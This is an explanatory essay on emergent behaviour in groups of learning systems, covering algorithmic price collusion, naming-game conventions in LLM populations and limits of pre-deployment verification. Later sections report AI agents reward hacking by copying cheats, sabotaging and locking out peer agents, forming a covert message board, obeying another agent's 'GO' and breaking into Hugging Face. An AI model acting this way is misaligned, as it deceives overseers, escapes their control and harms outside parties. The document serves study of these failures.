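For roads with different costs, Bielawski and colleagues prove that fast enough learning leads to chaos, even if drivers start with different habits and learn at different rates. The average share of drivers on each road still converges to its equilibrium value, so monthly averages alone would not show the problem. But average travel costs are higher than at equilibrium, because heavy congestion raises costs on some days by more than light traffic lowers them on others.

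It's harder to say how common such behaviour is outside hand-picked games. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) studies this by generating two-player games at random. Depending on the conditions, learning settled, cycled or became chaotic, sometimes in so many dimensions that the players' strategies looked effectively random. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* extends the analysis to larger groups and finds that a unique equilibrium becomes less likely as players are added. Random games may not resemble the ones engineers build, though, and a game's structure can greatly affect the outcome.

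### When learning is certain to settle

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes two kinds of game with convergence guarantees. In a potential game, a single function reflects every player's incentives, so a player who improves its own position also improves the function's value. Several learning methods converge to an equilibrium in such games. The two-road example is a potential game, which shows that the guarantee also depends on the speed of learning. In a strictly monotone game, roughly, each player's own costs are strong enough to damp the effects of the others' moves. There is then only one equilibrium, and simple gradient methods reach it. The xy game narrowly fails this condition, but meets it once the small costs are added.

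Few economic games belong to either class. A weaker guarantee covers all games if the players use "no-regret" methods, which in the long run do at least as well as the best single action in hindsight. Their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. But Bichler and colleagues warn that a game can have a great many of these equilibria, and that some include actions that are always worse than an alternative.

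*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain that this theorem relies on an unusual kind of game, in which payoffs coincide exactly, and on a demanding definition of convergence. Under a more ordinary definition, a rule that heads straight for a particular equilibrium succeeds in every game, but a player must first find that equilibrium, and no efficient method for doing so is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always converges will be impractical to compute in some games, unless a widely held belief about the difficulty of such problems is false. Engineers have no practical learning rule that is guaranteed to converge for every group of systems.

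### How pricing programs learn to charge more

Learning systems can also settle on behaviour that benefits them but harms everyone else. Pricing is the most thoroughly studied case. Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products, each using a Q-learning program to set its price. The competitive benchmark was a price of about 1.47, at which neither firm could increase its immediate profit by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

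In this market, each firm earns about 0.22 per period when both charge the competitive price and 0.34 when both charge the monopoly price. High prices are hard to maintain because a firm can earn more by undercutting its rival. If one firm charges 1.92 and the other 1.60, the cheaper firm earns about 0.41 and its rival 0.17.

The programs could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so each had 225 situations to deal with and a table of 3,375 values. After each period, a program updated one entry:

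new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profits, set at 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually stopped experimenting and relied on their tables. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to keep prices high or gave them any information about the market.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, ending each one once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). In their main setting the average was 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. The average was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Programs that had no memory or gave little weight to future profits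 stayed much closer to competitive prices.

High prices can also arise from a statistical error. Suppose each of two firms sells 100 − 20p + 12r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is about 3.57. If the two prices have always matched and each firm's software ignores the rival, its sales records fit the formula 100 − 8p, which makes customers look much less sensitive to price than they are. The software then calculates that the best price is 6.25, which is what a monopolist would charge. Real price histories rarely match perfectly, but *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple pricing systems with a wrong model of demand can reach high prices without exact synchronisation, threats or punishment.

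### Petrol stations and language models

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, because firms rarely disclose their software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not observe which stations adopted it, so they counted a station as an adopter if it showed at least two sudden changes in behaviour within four weeks, such as more frequent price changes and quicker responses to competitors.

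Clark and Ershov (2023), summarising the study they co-authored, report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. In markets with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. Bichler and colleagues quote a smaller figure from the study, 28%, for two-station markets. The final paper reports no increase in margins at stations without local competitors, or in two- and three-station markets where only some stations adopted.

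That pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since a tool that merely helped stations understand their customers should also have helped stations without competitors. Clark and Ershov also found that adopters in these small markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. They cannot tell whether competing stations bought the same software. If they did, the shared supplier might explain some of the effect without the programs having learned from one another.

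Language models may need far less experience to reach a similar result. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices in a repeated market. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small, apparently innocent changes in the wording of their instructions altered how high the prices went, and concern about price wars partly explained the behaviour. Language models can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which simulated firms run by language models specialised in different products, although they could not communicate directly.

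### Is it collusion or a failure to learn?

One of several criticisms of the simulations is that the programs take too long to learn. In a typical setting, the programs of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at five minutes per period. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train programs in simulation before using them. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also reports that more advanced algorithms learned to keep prices high much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs.

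The results also depend on the settings. Bichler and colleagues cite work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not end up with high prices, and they see little evidence that firms use Q-learning. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which prices were competitive when programs learned what every possible price would have earned, and higher when they learned only from the price they had charged. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies involve just two firms with identical programs. Economic theory predicts that high prices are harder to sustain with more firms.

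Researchers disagree more deeply about why the prices stay high. Calvano and colleagues think the programs learn to punish undercutting. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price in response, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both prices fell even further before they recovered, which Calvano and colleagues found hard to explain as a mechanical return to a resting point.

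Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found the same high prices and the same response to undercutting. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price, the other usually still responded by cutting its own. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same point or cycle, so the return after a price cut is weak evidence of punishment.

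They also calculated the most profitable policy against each trained partner with the partner's learning switched off. On average, it would have earned 17.5% more than the policy the program had learned. A single price cut did not raise profits, but a longer plan of undercutting usually would have, and the programs had never learned one. In five further pairs trained with the stopping rule that Calvano and colleagues used, the average gain was 10.4%.

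This last result is stronger evidence against effective punishment than the response to a price rise, since a rule that punishes any departure from the usual prices might also react to increases. It covers only simple Q-learning programs in one simulated market, so other kinds of programs may still learn real threats. Customers face equally high prices whether or not punishment sustains them, but the difference matters to a regulator. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that tests that look for punishment can miss high prices that persist without it.

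### First meetings between systems that trained apart

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also separated the trained pairs and matched programs that had not trained together. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Each program had learned to respond to one particular partner, and little of what it had learned was useful with others. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in new pairs when they left learning on. The profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, but the new pairs then raised prices again in less than a tenth of the original training time.

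Customers benefit when pricing programs fail to coordinate, but the same failure can be dangerous with robots. Suppose a manufacturer trains many pairs of delivery robots, each pair at its own doorway. In half of the pairs, the northbound robot learns to go first, and in the other half, the southbound robot does. Either convention works within a pair. But if a buyer combines a northbound robot from one pair with a southbound robot from another at random, there is a one in four chance that both will go first and collide, and the same chance that both will wait.

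In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) prepared two agents separately and then put them together in small grid worlds, as might happen with products from different vendors. Each agent lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching a target. In one layout, the agents started in separate rooms, equally far from the door between them, and each had a target in the other's room. Both took the shortest path, reached the door at the same time and blocked each other until the program stopped them after 30 steps.

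In another layout, the agents had to collect coins. One agent was equally far from two coins and sometimes headed for the one closer to its partner. The partner got there before it, then collected the next coin and the one after that, while the first agent followed and collected nothing.

Altmann and colleagues blame the specifications. The designers wanted the pair to finish quickly but gave each agent a goal that took no account of the other. Agents that had learned by trial and error failed this way, and so did agents that calculated their routes without learning. The separated pricing programs had conflicting habits from earlier partners, whereas these agents had never needed a convention because neither had ever had to share the door.

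The researchers repaired the door problem for the learning agents by giving one of them an extra target, which sent it on a short detour. Both agents then reached their goals in an average of 13 steps. The evidence is modest because the worlds were tiny and only six of the ten training runs for the door problem succeeded. The repair also relied on designers who had seen the failure and could change either agent. If two vendors had each added the same detour to their own robot, the robots would again have reached the door at the same time, two steps later.

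## What has been observed in groups of language model agents?

Pricing programs and grid-world agents affect one another only through their actions. Language model agents can also read what others write, so a message, a shared file or a teammate's code can change what an agent does next. An agent's response depends on the weights of its language model and on its context, which is all the text it receives before it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it opens. In most of the experiments described here, the weights stayed fixed, so the agents influenced one another only through the context. A test of one agent with an empty context can miss that influence.

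### How a population settles on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how agents come to share an arbitrary convention. They used the naming game, which earlier researchers had played with human volunteers. Their standard population had 24 agents, all running the same language model, and the "names" were ten letters of the alphabet. The game repeats four steps:

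1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the letters in a freshly shuffled order, and a record of its own last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points it scored.
3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.

Populations of all four language models tested ended up using a single letter, although the instructions mention only one partner and no reward depends on agreement across the population. Agents nearly always repeat a choice that has just succeeded and switch after one that has failed, so a letter with a small lead succeeds more often and gains more users.

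Over many runs, populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good. One possible reason is that individual agents favour certain letters. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore looked for letters between which a single agent has no preference. In 10,000 trials with an empty memory, the language model Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet populations of these agents settled on M more often than on Q.

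The preference appears at an agent's third interaction. The table shows Llama 3.1's choices after the eight most likely histories, with each history beside its mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped. "Q/M" means that the agent played Q and its partner played M.

| First two interactions | Chance of M next | Mirror image | Chance of Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q/M, then M/Q | 54.9% | M/Q, then Q/M | 15.2% |
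| Q/M, then M/M | 100% | M/Q, then Q/Q | 99.6% |
| Q/Q, then Q/M | 93.6% | M/M, then M/Q | 84.1% |
| M/M, then M/M | 99.9% | Q/Q, then Q/Q | 98.9% |

An agent with no preference would have the same percentage on both sides of a row. The biggest gap is in the first row, where the agent has failed once with each letter. The chance of choosing M averages 56.3% over the eight histories, and the first row accounts for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50%. M then appears in more successful meetings, and its lead grows.

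A tester could find this bias with a single agent, but only by giving it invented histories as well as an empty memory. With two letters and five remembered interactions, there are 1,024 possible full histories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) similarly extracted a language model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, then used them to simulate populations. The results agreed closely with direct runs. The collective bias is thus weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, since finding it requires running the simulation.

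Flint and colleagues used four language models to simulate populations of agents choosing between two words, and tested eleven word pairs. Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference that agents had individually, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", individual preferences were almost identical in all four models, yet two models' populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

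Group size also affects the outcome. As Flint and colleagues enlarged a population of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, then 98%, then 100%. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a pilot with a few dozen agents could show varied outcomes even if a full deployment would produce only one. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) similarly reports that, in groups of 20 to 500, the majority's influence on each agent tended to hold steady or increase slightly with size, while the agent's own preference tended to matter less.

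Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model and on which letter the population had adopted. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues for a simpler explanation: the game's update rule makes agreement almost automatic, and the models may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 language models, ten times each. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, although fewer could predict how the whole group would end up.

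In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that every model they asked answered as if it had a single opponent. If each pair stuck to its first success, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. They add that neither the collective bias nor the success of stubborn minorities fits a memorised script.

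Barrie and Törnberg have a good case about the agreement itself, since a simple mathematical model without language behaves in much the same way. But knowing the rules of coordination games gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. The origin of the agents' habits also matters little for verification, because the population has the bias either way. No agent's weights changed during the game, and each agent remembered only its last five interactions. The population still retained the convention because every new partner kept using it.

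### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

A forbidden practice can spread between agents in the same way as a harmless preference for one letter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments and wrote down the design and predictions for each in advance.

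Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task could not be completed. An honest agent could hand in correct code and accept the failed test, or report that the test was wrong. An agent might cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

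When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. From the second round, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had just submitted, with each submission labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Among agents with an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

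But 33% had cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. The first cheats therefore came from the instructions, and an ordinary test of one agent with the same wording would have revealed the problem.

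The difference between 94% and 4% may also arise partly because some problems prompt cheating in any agent that works on them. To separate the causes, Vaid gave agents prepared records and changed one feature at a time. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 44% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 96% did when Vaid added a single one. The same addition took GPT-4.1 agents from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra agents from 17% to 58%. The effect of a teammate's example on GPT-5.6 Luna is therefore large, but smaller than the comparison between 94% and 4% suggests.

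The next table shows what happened when Vaid altered a record that already contained a cheat. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and each row comes from a separate comparison.

| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the sentence about how acceptance works | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
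| Add a note admitting that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Post an honest agent's warning in the team chat, with no labels in the record | 64% | 21% |

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, a second agent reviewed each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. The record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. With the same warning in the chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

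Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn a method from it, since it is the only example of code that passes. The label experiments support the first explanation, because agents copied the same code more often when it was labelled as accepted. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Imitation of whatever is in the prompt therefore explains a good part of the effect, but not all. When lone agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, cheating rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to a teammate whose code had been accepted made no difference.

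To test whether the habit lasted, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation. All the models had fixed weights, so these experiments cannot show what would happen if developers used the accepted cheats as training data.

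Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, another 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and nothing was labelled. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the rate in that later round was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

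The network result is less certain than those of the experiments with prepared records. Most of the cheating neighbours began cheating during the run, so Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had one. Seeing honest teammates fail can also encourage cheating, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, while none did after seeing an empty record. Cheating spread on only one of the two problems used in the networks, and all 3,055 agents working on the other followed the rule.

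The experiments cover 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it works. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 16,129 of them. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

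In most of these experiments the "team" was a file that Vaid had prepared, so a tester can reproduce the effect with one agent and the right file, though it is hard to know which file to prepare. The live teams show that agents can produce the damaging record themselves.

### Groups that do worse than one agent

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held further facts that should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%.

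Random guessing would have scored 50%. The agents scored low because the decisive facts either never entered the discussion or did not change the outcome. The shared facts were misleading by design, so the low scores do not mean that the agents reasoned badly about what they knew. Testing one fully informed agent does not reveal this failure to pool information, because that agent already has all the facts.

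Anthropic also based an experiment on behaviour it had observed in deployment. Three copies of one language model each had to translate the same piece of server software into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each instruction was harmless by itself, but at most one agent could succeed. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to shut down one another's programs and lock one another out.

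The agents' instructions put them in conflict, much as when two delivery robots both have orders to go first, but did not tell them to sabotage each other. How the sabotage ended depended heavily on the model. Over 120 episodes per model, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in which the agents often explained their conflicting orders, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all. More skilled agents were not reliably more peaceful, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before they agreed to stop. Anthropic did not retrain the models during an episode, so both the hostility and the truces arose within a few hours of interaction.

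### Scenarios for electricity and welfare

Experiments cover the failures that researchers thought to provoke. In a December 2025 study for the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius and colleagues instead asked which interactions could harm a large part of society. They surveyed existing research, built two scenarios from it and sorted the resulting risks into a taxonomy. They also devised a notation for drawing which agents interact and how.

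One scenario is a smart grid, an electricity network in which software agents help match supply and demand. Darius and colleagues describe four patterns that could emerge there. Trading agents might make prices volatile by following one another, or keep prices high without an agreement. A mix of different agents might make markets chaotic, and agents might develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. The other scenario concerns social welfare, where interacting agents might create an implicit social scoring system, a rating of citizens that no designer asked for.

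Nobody ran the agents in these scenarios, so there is no comparison with a single agent, and no agent learned anything. The scenarios can show that a chain of events is conceivable and suggest requirements that engineers might otherwise forget to write down, but they cannot show how likely the chain is or whether real agents would take each step.

Some of the steps can be tested separately. Herding, for example, can occur without agents watching one another, because copies of the same language model tend to make the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic also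 saw agents match one another's prices without communicating directly, as in the pricing studies.

These results make the herding and pricing patterns in the smart grid more plausible. But they are weak evidence of how a real grid would behave, because its agents would probably come from different suppliers and have different information. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more than those in its experiments.

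### Agents with memory in a live setting

Laboratory games usually end after a few rounds, and the agents' memories are not kept. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six agents left running on their own virtual machines in February 2026, with email accounts, a chat server and permanent storage. The agents kept memory files and could edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

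The eleven resulting case studies include one agent passing unsafe practices to another. If an agent wrote such a practice into its memory or instructions, the agent could retain it after the conversation ended.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures are possible, not to measure how often they happen. People started most of the agents' actions, and the researchers let several users share an agent, against the software's security advice. The failures therefore resulted as much from the researchers' probing as from interaction between the agents.

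### The OpenAI agents that formed a group

The most thoroughly documented case of agents interacting badly outside a designed experiment occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, during internal training and evaluation runs. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, on tests of their ability to exploit software weaknesses. Instead, they found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They also gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

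The first message, on 12 May, was a request for a missing file. By July, agents were using the service as a message board to share discoveries, divide up the work and ask one another for help. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the week from 7 to 13 July and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to help one another cheat on their tests, and that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

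Most of the agents involved were stuck. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. They continued the attack for days without raising their scores.

OpenAI describes agents that gave up their own tasks to do what might help the group. One paused because it recognised that its next step would harm an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, but their refusals did not stop the group. Some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

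A test of one agent could have revealed some of the contributing behaviours, including the willingness to cheat and the refusal to give up on impossible tasks. It would not have shown agents accepting orders from one another, or what hundreds of them could achieve by pooling their discoveries. It is less clear how much the group changed its members. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites an agent that justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing the same. But he notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it at OpenAI may therefore have been the ones most inclined to cheat, whereas Vaid decided which agents would see a cheat.

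The agents invented the message board without any instruction that mentioned one, so imitation of the prompt does not fully explain their behaviour. Once the board existed, though, the influence of one agent's messages on another closely resembled the effect Vaid produced with a planted record.

The case is also limited evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these evaluations, and later found that its production instructions and software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same tests. Much of the account comes from the company responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked that the 91-page independent analysis cover only that one week in July.

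Unlike Vaid's agents, these ran on a model whose training had changed its behaviour in relevant ways. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. It believes the behaviour came from training in which agents were meant to work together. The group kept some of its knowledge on the message board, but some of its habits were in the model's weights. OpenAI unintentionally erased the board when it rebuilt the package service after an outage in early July. By 8 July, agents had made a new board.

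## Why does acquired knowledge undermine a proof made before deployment?

Suppose someone had proved a property of OpenAI's agents on 11 May 2026, the day before the first message appeared in the shared package service. The proof would have covered agents that had no messages to read there. By July many of them were using the service to help one another, so nobody could have relied on the proof, even if every step was correct.

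### What the proof covered and what is running

The argument applies to any group whose members learn. Write S₁ to Sₙ for the systems and K₁ to Kₙ for the knowledge each one had at the time of the proof. The proof establishes

S₁(K₁) ∥ … ∥ Sₙ(Kₙ) ∥ E ⊨ φ

where E now covers only what lies outside the group. The systems then start work and learn, so K₁ becomes K₁′, K₂ becomes K₂′ and so on. The group that is actually running is

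S₁(K₁′) ∥ … ∥ Sₙ(Kₙ′) ∥ E

and the theorem does not apply to it. A change in a single K is enough. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of workshops, reason in the same way. Verification assumes certain knowledge about the system and its environment, that knowledge changes during operation, and so proof at design time "is likely to be insufficient".

This does not mean that learning makes φ false. The property may well still hold, but engineers have lost their reason for believing it.

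Ordinary programs also change as they run. A lift controller stores the current floor, but nobody has to verify it again each time the lift moves, because the model includes every floor as a possible state. Acquired knowledge therefore undermines only proofs that treat knowledge as constant. If a model included everything the systems could learn, learning would move the group between states the proof already covered. The difficulty is the number of states. A lift has a few dozen floors, whereas a memory file of 1,000 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contents.

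### How two sensible updates cause a collision

The doorway example shows how the loss of a proof can lead to harm. This time the robots can also vary their speed. Robot A is six metres from the doorway when the two detect each other, and robot B is right beside it. Each decides what to do at that moment and does not check again. A's designers have programmed it to go first but to slow down as a precaution, so it takes 12 seconds to arrive. B's designers have programmed it to wait until A has passed. An engineer proves that the two robots never collide and that both get through.

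The robots then meet 300 times and keep records, and B waits every time. If B entered early in even 1% of meetings, the chance of seeing no early entry in 300 meetings would be less than 5%, so A has good evidence that B always yields. Slowing down delays A by nine seconds per meeting and has never made any difference, so A stops doing it.

Meanwhile, B's records show that A has never taken less than 12 seconds to arrive. B needs only five seconds to get through the doorway, so it starts entering at once. Both robots update overnight. The next morning, A arrives after three seconds and hits B, which needed two more seconds to get through.

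| Robot A | Robot B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Waits | A gets through, then B |
| Keeps its speed | Waits | A gets through sooner, then B |
| Slows down | Enters early | B is clear seven seconds before A arrives |
| Keeps its speed | Enters early | They collide |

Each robot learned that its own precaution was unnecessary. That belief fitted the data, but the data reflected the other robot's old policy, which still included a precaution. Either robot's caution was enough to prevent a collision, so changing one policy would have been safe, but both changed on the same night.

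The collision also requires both robots to change before either has observed the other's change, which is more likely when systems learn in batches on the same schedule. If A had updated a day earlier, B's records would have included fast arrivals, and B would have had no reason to enter early. If B had updated first, A would have seen B in the doorway and kept slowing down.

### Why the fault is hard to find and remove

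After the collision, engineers would normally look for the fault by comparing each robot with its design. But no designer wrote "B always yields", so no document specifies what A should have believed instead. In *System Design in the Era of IoT*, Sifakis (2018) argues more generally that there is nothing to verify learned components against, because nobody develops them from requirements that specify, for example, how a dog looks different from a cat.

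If A's knowledge is in the weights of a network, the engineers may not even find the belief that B always yields, because there may be no single number that represents it. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis accepts that researchers can prove restricted properties of networks, for instance that certain small changes to an input will not alter the output. But he argues that such results are no basis for verifying the behaviour of a whole system, and would rather have agents keep explicit knowledge that people can inspect.

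Explicit knowledge would make diagnosis easier, but Sifakis warns that an agent can record something as known when it is false. In the doorway example, even checking the records would not have revealed the danger, because an inspector who read "B always yields" in A's memory the day before the collision would have found it true.

The search is harder if A and B belong to competing companies, because each may be unwilling to disclose what its robot has learned, just as firms rarely disclose their pricing software. Each company would see only that its own robot's predictions had been right 300 times in a row.

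Even if the companies shared everything, the information would soon be out of date. The proof about A depends on the environment assumption that B waits, but B is itself learning. An engineer who corrects the assumption today must correct it again when B next changes. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that a system can also change its environment through its own actions. In the doorway, A's habit of slowing down taught B to enter early.

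Finally, there may be no faulty part to remove. Restoring either A's or B's old policy would prevent the collision, but neither robot is defective by itself. Systems that don't learn can also fail this way. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) describes four cars that arrive at a four-way stop, strictly follow the right-of-way rule and all wait for one another. Engineers can discover that deadlock before deployment because the rule stays the same. When systems learn, a dangerous combination of policies may not exist until after the engineers have finished checking.

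Engineers have four main ways to respond. They can stop the systems from learning, prove the property for everything the systems could learn, repeat the proof after each update, or rely on a part that does not depend on acquired knowledge.

### Freezing what the systems know

According to Sifakis, regulators certify an aircraft as a product that nobody may modify, including its hardware, so it stays exactly as it was when it was verified. Manufacturers therefore buy enough microprocessors in advance for an estimated 50 years of production. He contrasts this with Tesla, which in 2018 was updating its cars' software every month.

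A frozen system gradually becomes less suited to a changing world. Sifakis gives the example of a self-driving car that still runs but no longer navigates well because its map is several years old. Freezing one system also does little for a group if the others keep learning, because the frozen system's proof still rests on assumptions about them.

A language model agent can behave differently even after its weights are frozen, because its memory and the files it reads can still change. Vaid's agents kept the same weights throughout, but they became much more likely to cheat when the record they read contained a single cheat that had been accepted.

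To freeze such an agent completely, its owner would also have to prevent changes to its memory file, its instructions and any documents it retrieves. The agent could then no longer remember a customer or a finished job, which defeats the purpose of giving it a memory. In Sifakis's proposed architecture, the memory also holds the agent's picture of its current surroundings, so an agent with a frozen memory could not react to anything.

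Wiping an agent's memory after each task is a compromise that limits how much the agent can acquire, but not what happens during the task. Anthropic's three translating agents began sabotaging one another within a few hours, without any retraining.

### Proving the property for everything they could learn

Instead of preventing learning, engineers can try to prove that φ holds whatever the systems learn:

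for all K₁, …, Kₙ: S₁(K₁) ∥ … ∥ Sₙ(Kₙ) ∥ E ⊨ φ

When systems can store only a little knowledge, as with the short memories in the naming game, a computer can check every possibility. For larger memories, engineers can leave the knowledge out of the model and let each system take any action that some knowledge might lead to. The proof then covers every case, including many that would never occur.

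Fisher and colleagues do something similar with everything outside the agent they are verifying. Their model checker tries every combination of inputs the agent could receive, so the result does not depend on how the world or any other system behaves. In one example, a robot searches for survivors after an earthquake. They prove that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found somebody or that the area is empty.

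This generality means that fewer properties hold. If both delivery robots may do anything, "enter, enter" is possible and the safety proof fails. Designers can restore the proof by limiting what learning may change. Suppose B can learn anything about routes and speeds, but a fixed rule prevents it from entering until A has passed. Then only the first two rows of the table can occur, and neither ends in a collision, whatever A learns about its own speed.

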